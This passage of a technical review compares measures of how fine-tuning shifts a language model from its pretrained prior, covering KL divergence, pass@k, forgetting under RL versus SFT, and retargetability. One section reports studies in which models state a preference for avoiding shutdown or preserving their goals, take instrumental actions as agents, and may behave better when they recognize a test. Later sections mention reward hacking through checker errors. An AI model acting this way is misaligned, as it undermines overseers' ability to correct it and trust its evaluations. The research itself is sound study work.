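|---|---|---|
| 4B pretrained | 65.9 | 23.5 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| 30B pretrained | 60.0 | 25.4 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2 | 4.2 |

The prohibition worked much better on the tuned models, so a short instruction did not make the pretrained models behave like the tuned ones. The pretrained models also responded less to encouragement, which suggests that much of the gap comes from how well a model follows instructions. Three worked examples, as in Lin and colleagues' method, might have narrowed the gap.

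The comparison is less certain because Hoscilowicz left out nonsensical answers, which only the pretrained models produced. The smaller pretrained model's rate of 65.91 percent must be 29 out of 44, so more than a third of its answers were left out. Nobody can tell what sensible answers the model would have given instead.

### How little training restores the old behavior?

A third kind of probe trains the tuned model further and records how quickly its behavior from before tuning returns. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a pretrained model resists fine-tuning and a tuned model rebounds toward the pretrained distribution under further training. They expect this because pretraining uses far more data than alignment does.

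One study tested resistance by saving three checkpoints during SFT and collecting responses from each. It then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' responses, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses. Training loss was lower in the second case in all 27 comparisons, though in one it was only slightly lower (0.1719 versus 0.1721).

Lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the backward direction is easier. The training loss on a dataset equals the model's KL divergence from the data plus the entropy of the data. If one checkpoint's responses have an entropy of 0.15 nats per token and another's have 0.20, two models that learned them equally well would show different losses. The experiment also goes back only to an earlier SFT checkpoint, not to the pretrained model.

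The rebound experiment by Ji and colleagues measures behavior. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after training on unsafe or negative ones. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

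These results show that a small dataset can reverse much of the earlier tuning, but not that the model is returning to its pretrained state. Unsafe examples teach unsafe behavior directly, so the model may be learning something new. A better test would train on neutral text and check whether several unrelated behaviors of the pretrained model returned at the same time. The theory's main theorem also may not apply to the experiments, because it describes one model fitted to all the datasets combined, while the experiments train on them in sequence. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples.

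Fast reversal can also result from details of the data. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then on safe advice. Misalignment fell sharply within about 40 examples and stayed low even when they trained the model on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The number of examples needed for reversal therefore depends on the data as well as the model. The experiment doesn't refute elasticity, because it reverses a different kind of tuning from Ji and colleagues'.

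### Power-related choices before and after tuning

Some probes test whether a model would accept a shutdown, seek resources or protect its current goals. In early work from 2022, Perez and colleagues gave questionnaires to models at different stages of RLHF. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they found that models with more RLHF stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, and that larger models stated a stronger preference for preserving their goals.

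Recent studies that include a pretrained model suggest the opposite. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. They presented each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, and included multiple-choice questions in the last part of pretraining so that the models would know the format.

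On the questions that Tice and colleagues drew from articles, the ordinary pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. After SFT and DPO, and with an added system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rate was 34 percent. The system prompt accounts for part of that drop. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the starting value is hard to interpret, and the drop could partly reflect a better understanding of the questions.

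Comparisons between pretrained models are more informative, since all of them handled the format equally well. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1 percent of the data, lowered the pretrained model's rate from 45 to 9 percent. After both models were tuned the same way and given the same system prompt, its rate was still 9 percent, 25 points below the ordinary model's, so the prior had a lasting effect. But the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI started at 51 percent and ended below the ordinary model, so the order of two models before tuning does not always predict their order afterward.

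In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave all 76 InstrumentalEval tasks to 16 checkpoints from the later training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, starting after SFT. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8 to 35.5 |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6 to 48.7 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2 to 57.9 |
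| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2 to 31.6 |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3 to 19.7 |

The fall from SFT to the final model is reasonably well supported. Thirteen tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and three changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. Alparslan and colleagues also found a fall in the 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

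They also report a rise early in RLVR, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the total rise occurred during DPO. The other nine RLVR checkpoints up to step 600 lie between 31.6 and 40.8 percent, close to the DPO value, so the peak at step 200 may be noise. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the answers from step 200, compared with 88 percent for the final model.

The 1,024-token limit that Alparslan and colleagues set on answers could explain the later decline without a change in disposition. RLVR often lengthens a model's reasoning, and a model that reaches the limit before choosing a plan can't state an instrumental one. They also mention constraints that keep the policy near a reference as a possible cause, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the RL stage for this model had no KL penalty.

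The pretrained checkpoint of OLMo 3 is public, so the fine-tuned models could be compared with it on power-related choices. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison for harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the pretrained 7B model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent for the final Think model and 3.9 percent for the final Instruct model. But a version trained with RL on general tasks directly after pretraining had higher unsafe rates than the pretrained model on both of the paper's tests. RL alone doesn't make a model safer, though these checkpoints also differ in their training data.

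### Stated choices, enacted choices and recognized tests

Scoring power-related answers often requires judging their purpose. A rubric in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) counts a response as avoiding shutdown if it raises practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of a transition, that serve to keep the AI system running. But the same objections could be honest advice about a badly planned transition. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* also notes that a model that chooses in a questionnaire to keep running does not show that it has a motive to survive.

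A model's stated choices may also differ from its actions when it has tools. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested ten models as agents on seven tasks. Two Gemini models took instrumental actions in 57 of 336 runs and the other eight models in 29 of 1,344, a difference of 14.8 percentage points with an interval from 5.2 to 26.6. The interval is wide because the runs cover only a few tasks. These results don't measure the effect of fine-tuning, which would require testing the pretrained version of each model too. Pretrained models are hard to test as agents because they may fail to use the tools. Tice and colleagues measure only stated choices because, they say, their models lack the abilities needed for such tests. The Qwen3 and OLMo-3 comparisons also measure only stated choices.

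A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Suppose a pretrained model and its tuned version would both resist a real shutdown 30 percent of the time, but the tuned version recognizes two thirds of the test prompts and always complies on those. Its measured rate would be 10 percent, even though it would still resist 30 percent of real shutdowns. Alparslan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their tasks on strategically appearing aligned, where the decline could mean that the model reasons less in this way, or only that it expresses such reasoning less often. Comparing obvious tests with realistic tasks of equal difficulty would help distinguish the two.

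A related problem is that a fixed set of prompts can reveal a behavior but can't rule it out, because the behavior may depend on a condition that none of the prompts contain. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some treatments for emergent misalignment produced models that passed the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt contained a particular context.

When a developer has released neither the weights nor the pretrained checkpoint, behavioral probes are the only one of the five kinds of measurement that outsiders can use. Outsiders can compare successive public versions, but without the pretrained model they can't tell how much of the behavior came from fine-tuning. They can also fine-tune a closed model themselves if the developer offers this as a service. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with GPT-4o, which let them compare its behavior before and after. For the open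 models, Schreiber and Goldstein could also examine a checkpoint every five steps and see when the misalignment began, but they didn't have access to GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints.

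## Where the measures disagree

The measures can rank the same models in different orders. The table shows an example with one prompt and four possible answers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, of which only *d* is correct. The first row gives the pretrained model's probabilities for these answers. Three separate training runs from this model produce models P, Q and R. P swaps the probabilities of *a* and *b*, Q puts nearly all of its probability on *a*, and R makes *d* five times as likely.

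| Model | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | KL from pretrained (nats) | Change in entropy (nats) | Most likely answer | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | *a* | 0.15 |
| P | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 | *b* | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.80 | *a* | 0 |
| R | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.10 | *a* | 0.56 |

Q changed the most by KL and R the least, but R changed the most by pass@16. P has the same pass@16 and entropy as the pretrained model, even though it is the only one of the three whose most likely answer changed.

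The rankings differ because each measure uses the four probabilities differently. KL weights each log ratio by the tuned model's probability, so the fivefold rise in the probability of *d* in R adds only 0.05 × ln 5 = 0.08 nats, and the small declines of the other answers cancel about half of that. Entropy stays the same if answers swap probabilities, and pass@16 depends only on the probability of *d*.

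### Does KL predict forgetting?

One way to choose between measures is to test which predicts some other effect of training. The best-known result of this kind concerns forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025; ICLR 2026) compares how much models forget under RL and SFT when both methods reach the same performance on a new task.

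The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. The RL runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The SFT runs in mathematics and chemistry used example solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

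Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so comparing one RL run with one SFT run could be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks barely moved with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

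To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed far more runs than were practical with language models, so they built a small test called ParityMNIST. A simple network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so many different policies are equally correct. They pretrained the network on this task and on recognizing clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

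| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π_ref‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The best predictor is the KL divergence averaged over what the starting model would write, whereas the usual RL penalty averages over what the fine-tuned model writes. In the four-answer example, the first KL is 0.21 nats for P, 0.03 for R and infinite for Q, because Q never gives *c* or *d*. The two directions scored similarly, though, at 0.96 and 0.93, and both did much better than any comparison of weights.

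Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The Fisher-weighted distance did little better than the others, even though it weighted each parameter by its estimated importance on inputs from the old task. The table has no value for update sparsity, which disappeared when the researchers trained in 32-bit precision, or for the rank of the update, which was full for every method. The researchers did not test entropy or pass@k.

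When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, RL and SFT with two different sets of labels all fell on the same curve, which is stronger evidence than a correlation within a single run. When they plotted forgetting against the change in activations, each training method had its own curve. The KL fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in the estimates. The figures for the other predictors come only from the small network.

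They also manipulated the KL directly. For each digit, they calculated the correct-parity label distribution closest to the starting model's. A model trained with SFT on labels from this distribution forgot less than one trained with RL, which supports the idea that RL's advantage comes from its low KL. But this is an easy case, because the pretraining labels were random digits of the right parity. The calculated labels were probably similar, so the run was close to continuing half of the pretraining.

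### Why RL tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's low KL to on-policy training, which means learning from responses sampled from the current policy. RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers, so they compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the two effects. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learns only from correct answers are on-policy. SFT and SimPO learn from text that other models wrote, and SimPO uses wrong answers as well as correct ones. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL, so learning from wrong answers was not the main cause.

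The theoretical argument treats each RL step as two operations. The policy samples answers and discards the wrong ones, which gives the distribution closest to the current policy among all those that are always correct. Training then fits the policy to what remains. Suppose a different reward in the four-answer example accepts both *b* and *d*. The pretrained model gives them a combined probability of 0.31. Discarding the other answers keeps the 30-to-1 ratio between them, so *b* gets 0.97 and *d* gets 0.03, and the resulting policy is

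$$-\ln 0.31\approx 1.17\ \text{nats}$$

from the pretrained model. SFT on demonstrations that always give *d* would earn the same reward but end 4.6 nats away. With demonstrations that always give *b*, it would end 1.20 nats away, almost as close as the best possible policy. SFT therefore moves far only if its examples are unlikely under the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these two operations leads to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref). The proof assumes a success-or-failure reward and a family of policies with a particular geometry, which neural networks generally lack. Even the closest correct policy may be far from the starting model. If that model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, every policy that always solves it is at least 6.9 nats away.

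The theorem and the forgetting result concern opposite directions of KL, but for any fixed success rate, one policy minimizes both. This policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for self-distillation, a method in which a model learns from its own predictions. The paper assumes the link between KL and forgetting, so its conclusions about forgetting depend on that link.

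Actual RL runs don't seem to stop at this ideal policy. The ideal policy would keep the starting model's mix of correct solutions, but trained models have usually produced a narrower range.

Other theoretical work depends on its assumptions too. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), imitation forgot slightly less than RL when the policy had a single peak, but RL forgot less when the policy had separate peaks for old and new behavior. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that SFT on new data alone removes the old behavior entirely, while RL with a KL penalty barely disturbs it. Part of RL's advantage in this analysis comes from the assumption that its target explicitly includes the old behavior.

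### Replications and objections

Chen and colleagues independently found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their results for KL are more mixed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after training on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. "Loss" is the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, and KL is averaged over the starting model's responses. Self-SFT trains on the starting model's correct answers, while SFT uses answers from a larger model.

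| Method | Instructions: KL | Loss | Knowledge: KL | Loss | Arithmetic: KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

On every task, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest loss, as *RL's Razor* would predict. The prediction holds less well between the two kinds of SFT. Including the same three tasks on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the SFT version with the larger KL forgot less in four of six comparisons. KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. GRPO on arithmetic had more than ten times the KL of self-SFT on general knowledge, but lost 0.9 points rather than 14. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting.

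The self-SFT runs are another problem for the explanation. A model's own correct answers are a sample from the fully correct policy closest to the original model, so training on them should move the model very little. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained this way on general knowledge, ended with a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With GRPO, it ended with a KL of 4.1 and lost 0.3 points. The distribution the examples come from evidently doesn't determine where the model ends up. Chen and colleagues found that generating new examples at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

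The learning rate is another likely factor. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches for SFT. On tool use with Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered new-task accuracy by 1 point but preserved 9 more points on older abilities. They also revisited a case in which Llama-3.1-8B had lost 38.5 points on other tasks after Chen and colleagues' SFT, and found an SFT setting that learned as much as GRPO with almost no forgetting. The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor* used no SFT learning rate below 0.00001, so they may have missed such settings.

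In the main comparison by Joshi and colleagues, on-policy training still had an advantage on one of the three tasks, American bar exam questions. The best SFT setting gained 23.3 points on that task and lost 9.9 on older abilities, while on-policy self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Their results overall cast doubt on whether avoiding forgetting requires on-policy data, but not on the link between KL and forgetting, because a lower learning rate may also reduce the KL.

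*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested that link on models that learned new facts from documents. With synthetic news articles, a larger KL on the training text correlated with more forgetting (0.22 to 0.54). With biomedical articles, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation rests on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. None did, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the link.

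*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger-sounding objection, but it measures KL on the older tasks, whereas the claim in *RL's Razor* concerns KL on the new one. After training on science questions, its RL model kept more of its older abilities than its SFT model did, despite a larger KL from the starting model. The RL run also began from the SFT model, so the two are successive stages of training rather than alternatives.

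In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) likewise reports heavy forgetting after replacing on-policy RL with SFT. Retention also depended on starting from a large pretrained model and training with LoRA, so on-policy data was not enough by itself.

KL on the new task is therefore a good explanation for why RL and SFT cause different amounts of forgetting at their usual settings. The evidence is much weaker for using it to compare similar SFT runs or models trained on different tasks.

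### Averages and rare outcomes

Two fine-tuned models with the same KL from the pretrained model can change the probability of a rare outcome by very different amounts. P is 0.21 nats from the pretrained model and gives *d* the same probability as before. Another model, also 0.21 nats away, could raise *d* from 1 to 12.5 percent and scale down the other answers evenly, which would raise pass@16 from 0.15 to 0.88.

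RL forgets less than SFT in the forgetting studies, but pass@k crossovers suggest that RL can make a model lose solutions it would eventually have found before training. Both can be true because the forgetting studies measure average scores on unrelated benchmarks, while pass@k at large *k* measures rare successes, usually on the kind of problem used in RL training. A model can therefore keep its general abilities while losing unusual solutions to mathematics problems.

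### Task prompts and other prompts

Forgetting happens on old tasks, so the most direct way to predict it is to measure KL there. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has fully learned an old task, the rise in its loss on that task's data is exactly the expected KL between its old and new predictions. For rewards, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit from the KL over whole responses to the old task's prompts. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the average reward can fall by at most

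$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

A KL of 0.02 nats therefore allows a drop of at most 10 percentage points. The formula gives no useful limit at 2 nats or more.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the new task instead because a language model has too many old abilities to test. Their measure works only if changes on the new task's prompts correlate with changes elsewhere. In their small network, training steps that caused a larger KL on the digits also tended to push the weights in a direction that harmed clothing recognition. They say they don't know why this happens.

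Fine-tuning can completely change a model's arithmetic without affecting its other answers, but training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior well beyond that task, as in emergent misalignment. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes one way that training on harmless-looking examples can affect other tasks. In its simplified classifier, SFT on entirely correct labels also fits the style of the examples, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. RL avoids the problem in this classifier because its reward does not favor one correct style over another.

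The prompts can even determine whether a model seems to move away from its pretrained prior or back toward it. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news articles, its knowledge of them improved, while its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 49.9 to 24.5 percent, close to the pretrained model's 27.4. Across seven tests and four models, the skills that had gained the most from earlier tuning generally lost the most from the new training. The researchers conclude that further training returns a model toward its pretrained behavior. Similar scores are weak evidence of that, since two models can fail the same problems in different ways. The correlation between gains and losses also arises partly from how they are calculated, because both use the model's score from just before the new training.

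### The spread of one model and the difference between two

Entropy can be understood as a distance, but from the wrong reference. For a model choosing among *n* answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\ln n-H(\pi)$$

so a fall in entropy means that the model has moved away from choosing all answers equally often. The pretrained model and P are both 0.46 nats from the uniform distribution. R is 0.36 nats away and Q is 1.25.

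The pretrained model is far from uniform, so a model's distance from one is a poor guide to its distance from the other. Suppose training had put a probability of 0.97 on *d* and the remaining 0.03 on *a*. The resulting model would have the same entropy as Q but would be 4.35 nats from the pretrained model instead of 0.40.

### Parameters and function

The four-answer example can include weights if each model's only weights are the logits of the four answers, set to the logarithms of their probabilities. The weight distance from the pretrained model is then 0.98 for P and 1.61 for R, although R has only a fifth of P's KL. The order reverses because making an answer five times as likely requires the same change in its logit whether it starts at 0.01 percent or 1 percent, while the effect on KL depends on how often the model gives that answer.

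Joshi and colleagues tracked several absolute and relative norms of the weight change while training real models, hoping to detect forgetting early without testing older abilities. None of the norms noticeably separated the runs that forgot heavily from those that did not. Weight change also performed poorly in ParityMNIST.

Comparisons of internal structure have done better at separating RL from SFT, at least in single experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared how each model's activations grouped the paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same grouping as in the starting model, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. Rojas Nunez and colleagues identified the attention heads that mattered for chemistry answers and found that RL kept about 68 percent of the original set and SFT 52 percent. Neither result shows that preserving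 this structure prevented forgetting.

### What each measure needs and misses

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | Responses from the tuned model and both models' probabilities for them | How far the probabilities of whole responses have moved on the chosen prompts | The loss of a response that the reference gave 1 percent of the time, which adds only about 0.01 nats |
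| Token-level divergence | Both models' next-token distributions after the same text | The positions where the models would continue differently | A difference that appears only after text outside the sample |
| Entropy | One model's next-token distributions | How concentrated that model's choices are | Two answers trading probabilities |
| Pass@k | A checker and at least *k* answers per problem from each model | Rare successes that training added or removed | A new method that reaches the same correct answers equally often |
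| Weight distance | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | The size of the update and, layer by layer, its location | Whether an update of a given size strengthened a behavior or reversed it |
| Behavioral probe | A fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule | A change in the conduct that the rule scores | Conduct that depends on a condition absent from the prompts |

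## Which measures bear on retargetability

The five measures compare a tuned model with its reference, whereas retargetability depends on what the same training would have produced under another reward. Some can still help by indicating how large a difference in reward would be needed to overcome the prior, or whether training would ever sample the alternative behavior. Others can compare two models trained with different rewards. RL with a KL penalty is a good starting point because the effect of the prior has an exact formula there.

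### How much reward it takes to overcome the prior

Take a single prompt and let the reference be the pretrained prior $\pi_0$. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL. Define a new policy by reweighting the prior:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

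$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Now suppose that every response has one of two outcomes, *A* or *B*, and that all responses with the same outcome earn the same reward. Adding up the probabilities within each outcome gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}\,e^{(r_B-r_A)/\beta}$$

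*B* therefore becomes more likely than *A* only if

$$r_B-r_A>\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

If the prior gives *B* a probability of 0.001 and β is 0.05, *B*'s reward must exceed *A*'s by at least 0.345 for *B* to win. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that *B* leads *A* by more than *t* is $(1-t)^2/2$, so *B* wins for about 21 percent of reward pairs. With an even prior, it would win for 50 percent. The table shows this share for other values.

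| Prior probability of *B* | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.001 | 43% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.000001 | 37% | 5% | 0 |

A coefficient as small as the 0.001 in *Euston* does little to preserve the prior at the optimum. If *B* had a prior probability of 0.001, it would need a lead of only 0.007.

Strict simple retargetability fails here whenever the prior gives *A* more probability than *B*. Suppose *A* earns 0.6 and *B* earns 0.5. *A* wins, and still wins after the rewards are swapped, because *B*'s lead of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.345. The definition requires one permutation that works for every reward favoring *A*, so a single near-tie violates it. The guarantee that at least half of each orbit favors *B* then fails too. Turner and Tadepalli exclude exact ties from one of their examples because the algorithm's inductive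 bias would decide the outcome. With a KL penalty, the prior decides every case in which *B*'s lead is below the threshold.

It is more useful to measure retargetability by degree, as the share of reward pairs for which swapping the two rewards changes the winner. That share is 43 percent with the prior at 0.001 and β at 0.05, while with an even prior it includes every pair except ties.

The formula describes the best policy for the penalized objective, but GRPO also rescales the reward, dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of 16 responses have outcome *B* and *B* has the higher reward, each of the four gets an advantage of 1.73, whether the difference in reward is 0.01 or 1. A small difference therefore pushes the policy as hard as a large one, provided that both outcomes appear in the group.

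### Training without a penalty

As β approaches zero, so does the threshold. The prior can then affect the result only through which responses are sampled during training and the path training takes before it stops.

Stopping early acts much like a penalty. In the idealized update that *Exploration vs Exploitation* uses, each step multiplies a token's old probability by $e^{\eta\times\text{advantage}}$ and rescales, where η is the step size. If we treat *A* and *B* as two such tokens with exact advantages, *n* steps multiply the odds of *B* by $e^{n\eta(r_B-r_A)}$, which gives the penalized optimum with β = 1/(*n*η). With a step size of 0.1 and a reward lead of 0.5, *B* takes 139 steps to overtake *A* if its prior is 0.001, and one step if the two priors are equal.

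Real runs have to estimate the advantages from samples, which makes matters worse for a rare outcome.

### Outcomes that training never samples

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the extreme case with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They consider a reward that gives each kind of item a fixed value and adds up the values of the items the agent holds at the end of an episode. DQN, an RL algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to train an agent that leaves the first room. This is true however the values are assigned, so permuting them can't retarget DQN to the other rooms.

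An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could find a sword. If its agent stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two items' values sends the agent out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which searches much more of the level, to be even more retargetable. They argue from what each algorithm can explore and don't report training runs with permuted rewards.

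For a language model, whether training reaches an outcome depends on the number of samples. An outcome with a probability of one in a million appears at least once in 100,000 samples with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx0.095$$

In about nine out of ten runs of that size, changing the reward for this outcome would have no effect, unless training on other responses first made it more common.

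This is the pass@k formula with a different definition of success. To judge whether a model could learn from a new reward, researchers need to measure the starting checkpoint's coverage of the behavior that reward favors, with *k* set to the number of samples training will draw. Published pass@k curves for correct answers show this coverage only for rewards that favor correct answers.

The right *k* also depends on how many training problems allow the behavior. If a response type has a probability of one in 100,000 and is possible on only one problem, 20 visits with 16 responses each have a 0.3 percent chance of producing it. If it's possible on all of 10,000 training problems, a single pass has an 80 percent chance.

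The same limit applies when the reward is faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR checkers, points out that a policy can't learn to exploit a checker's error if it is too weak to write a response that triggers the error. The review cites a case in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted such reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

Coverage alone is not enough, because a rare response still competes with common ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR mainly reinforces responses the base model already finds likely. When the correct solutions are improbable, training may instead reinforce the model's most confident answers, even if they are wrong. This fits Yang's data, where the reference model solved two AIME problems equally often but the tuned model could still solve only one of them.

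### What KL can rule out

KL gives a different kind of limit. Suppose that *B* has probability *p* under the prior and *q* after training. By the chain rule, the KL over whole responses equals the KL between the outcome probabilities plus the average KL among responses with the same outcome. The latter can't be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\geq q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

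The two sides are equal if training changes only the total probability of each outcome and leaves the mix of responses within it alone.

Raising the probability of *B* from 0.001 to 0.5 requires a KL of at least 2.8 nats, and raising it to 0.99 requires at least 6.8. The bound also gives the maximum probability of *B* for a measured KL. If *B* starts at 0.001 and the tuned model is 0.5 nats from the prior, *B* now has a probability of at most 13 percent. At 0.1 nats, the maximum is 3.7 percent. These limits apply to every outcome that started at 0.001, including those nobody thought to test.

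To assess retargetability on a given prompt, researchers need the KL divergence over whole responses to that prompt. A low average over many prompts is weaker evidence, since an average of 0.03 nats can come from 3 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest.

A large KL could come entirely from small changes in wording among responses with outcome *A*, so it does not show that *B* became more likely.

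A small KL divergence from the pretrained model does not show that the prior was hard to change with reward. On-policy RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model, so the rewarded behavior may already have been common before fine-tuning.

A run that nearly eliminates a rare response has a small KL but also raises the threshold for later retargeting. Suppose the first run lowers *B* from 1 percent to one in a million, and a second run starts from the resulting model and uses it as the reference, with β = 0.05. At the optimum, *B* would win for 5 percent of reward pairs, compared with 30 percent if the second run had started from the original model.

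### Several rewards, one checkpoint

These calculations help predict the effect of another reward, but training again with that reward tests it directly. A tuned model can differ from its reference because of the reward, the choice of prompts, the answer format or a side effect of the algorithm. If two models start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data with the same settings but different rewards, any difference between them must come from the reward or chance.

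Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, some of which had little or nothing to do with correctness, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent, and 65 percent of its answers contained Python code. The table shows the change in accuracy after 300 steps and the share of answers containing Python code after 150 steps.

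| Reward given for | Change in accuracy | Answers with Python |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points | 47% |
| The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 | 72% |
| A common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 | 86% |
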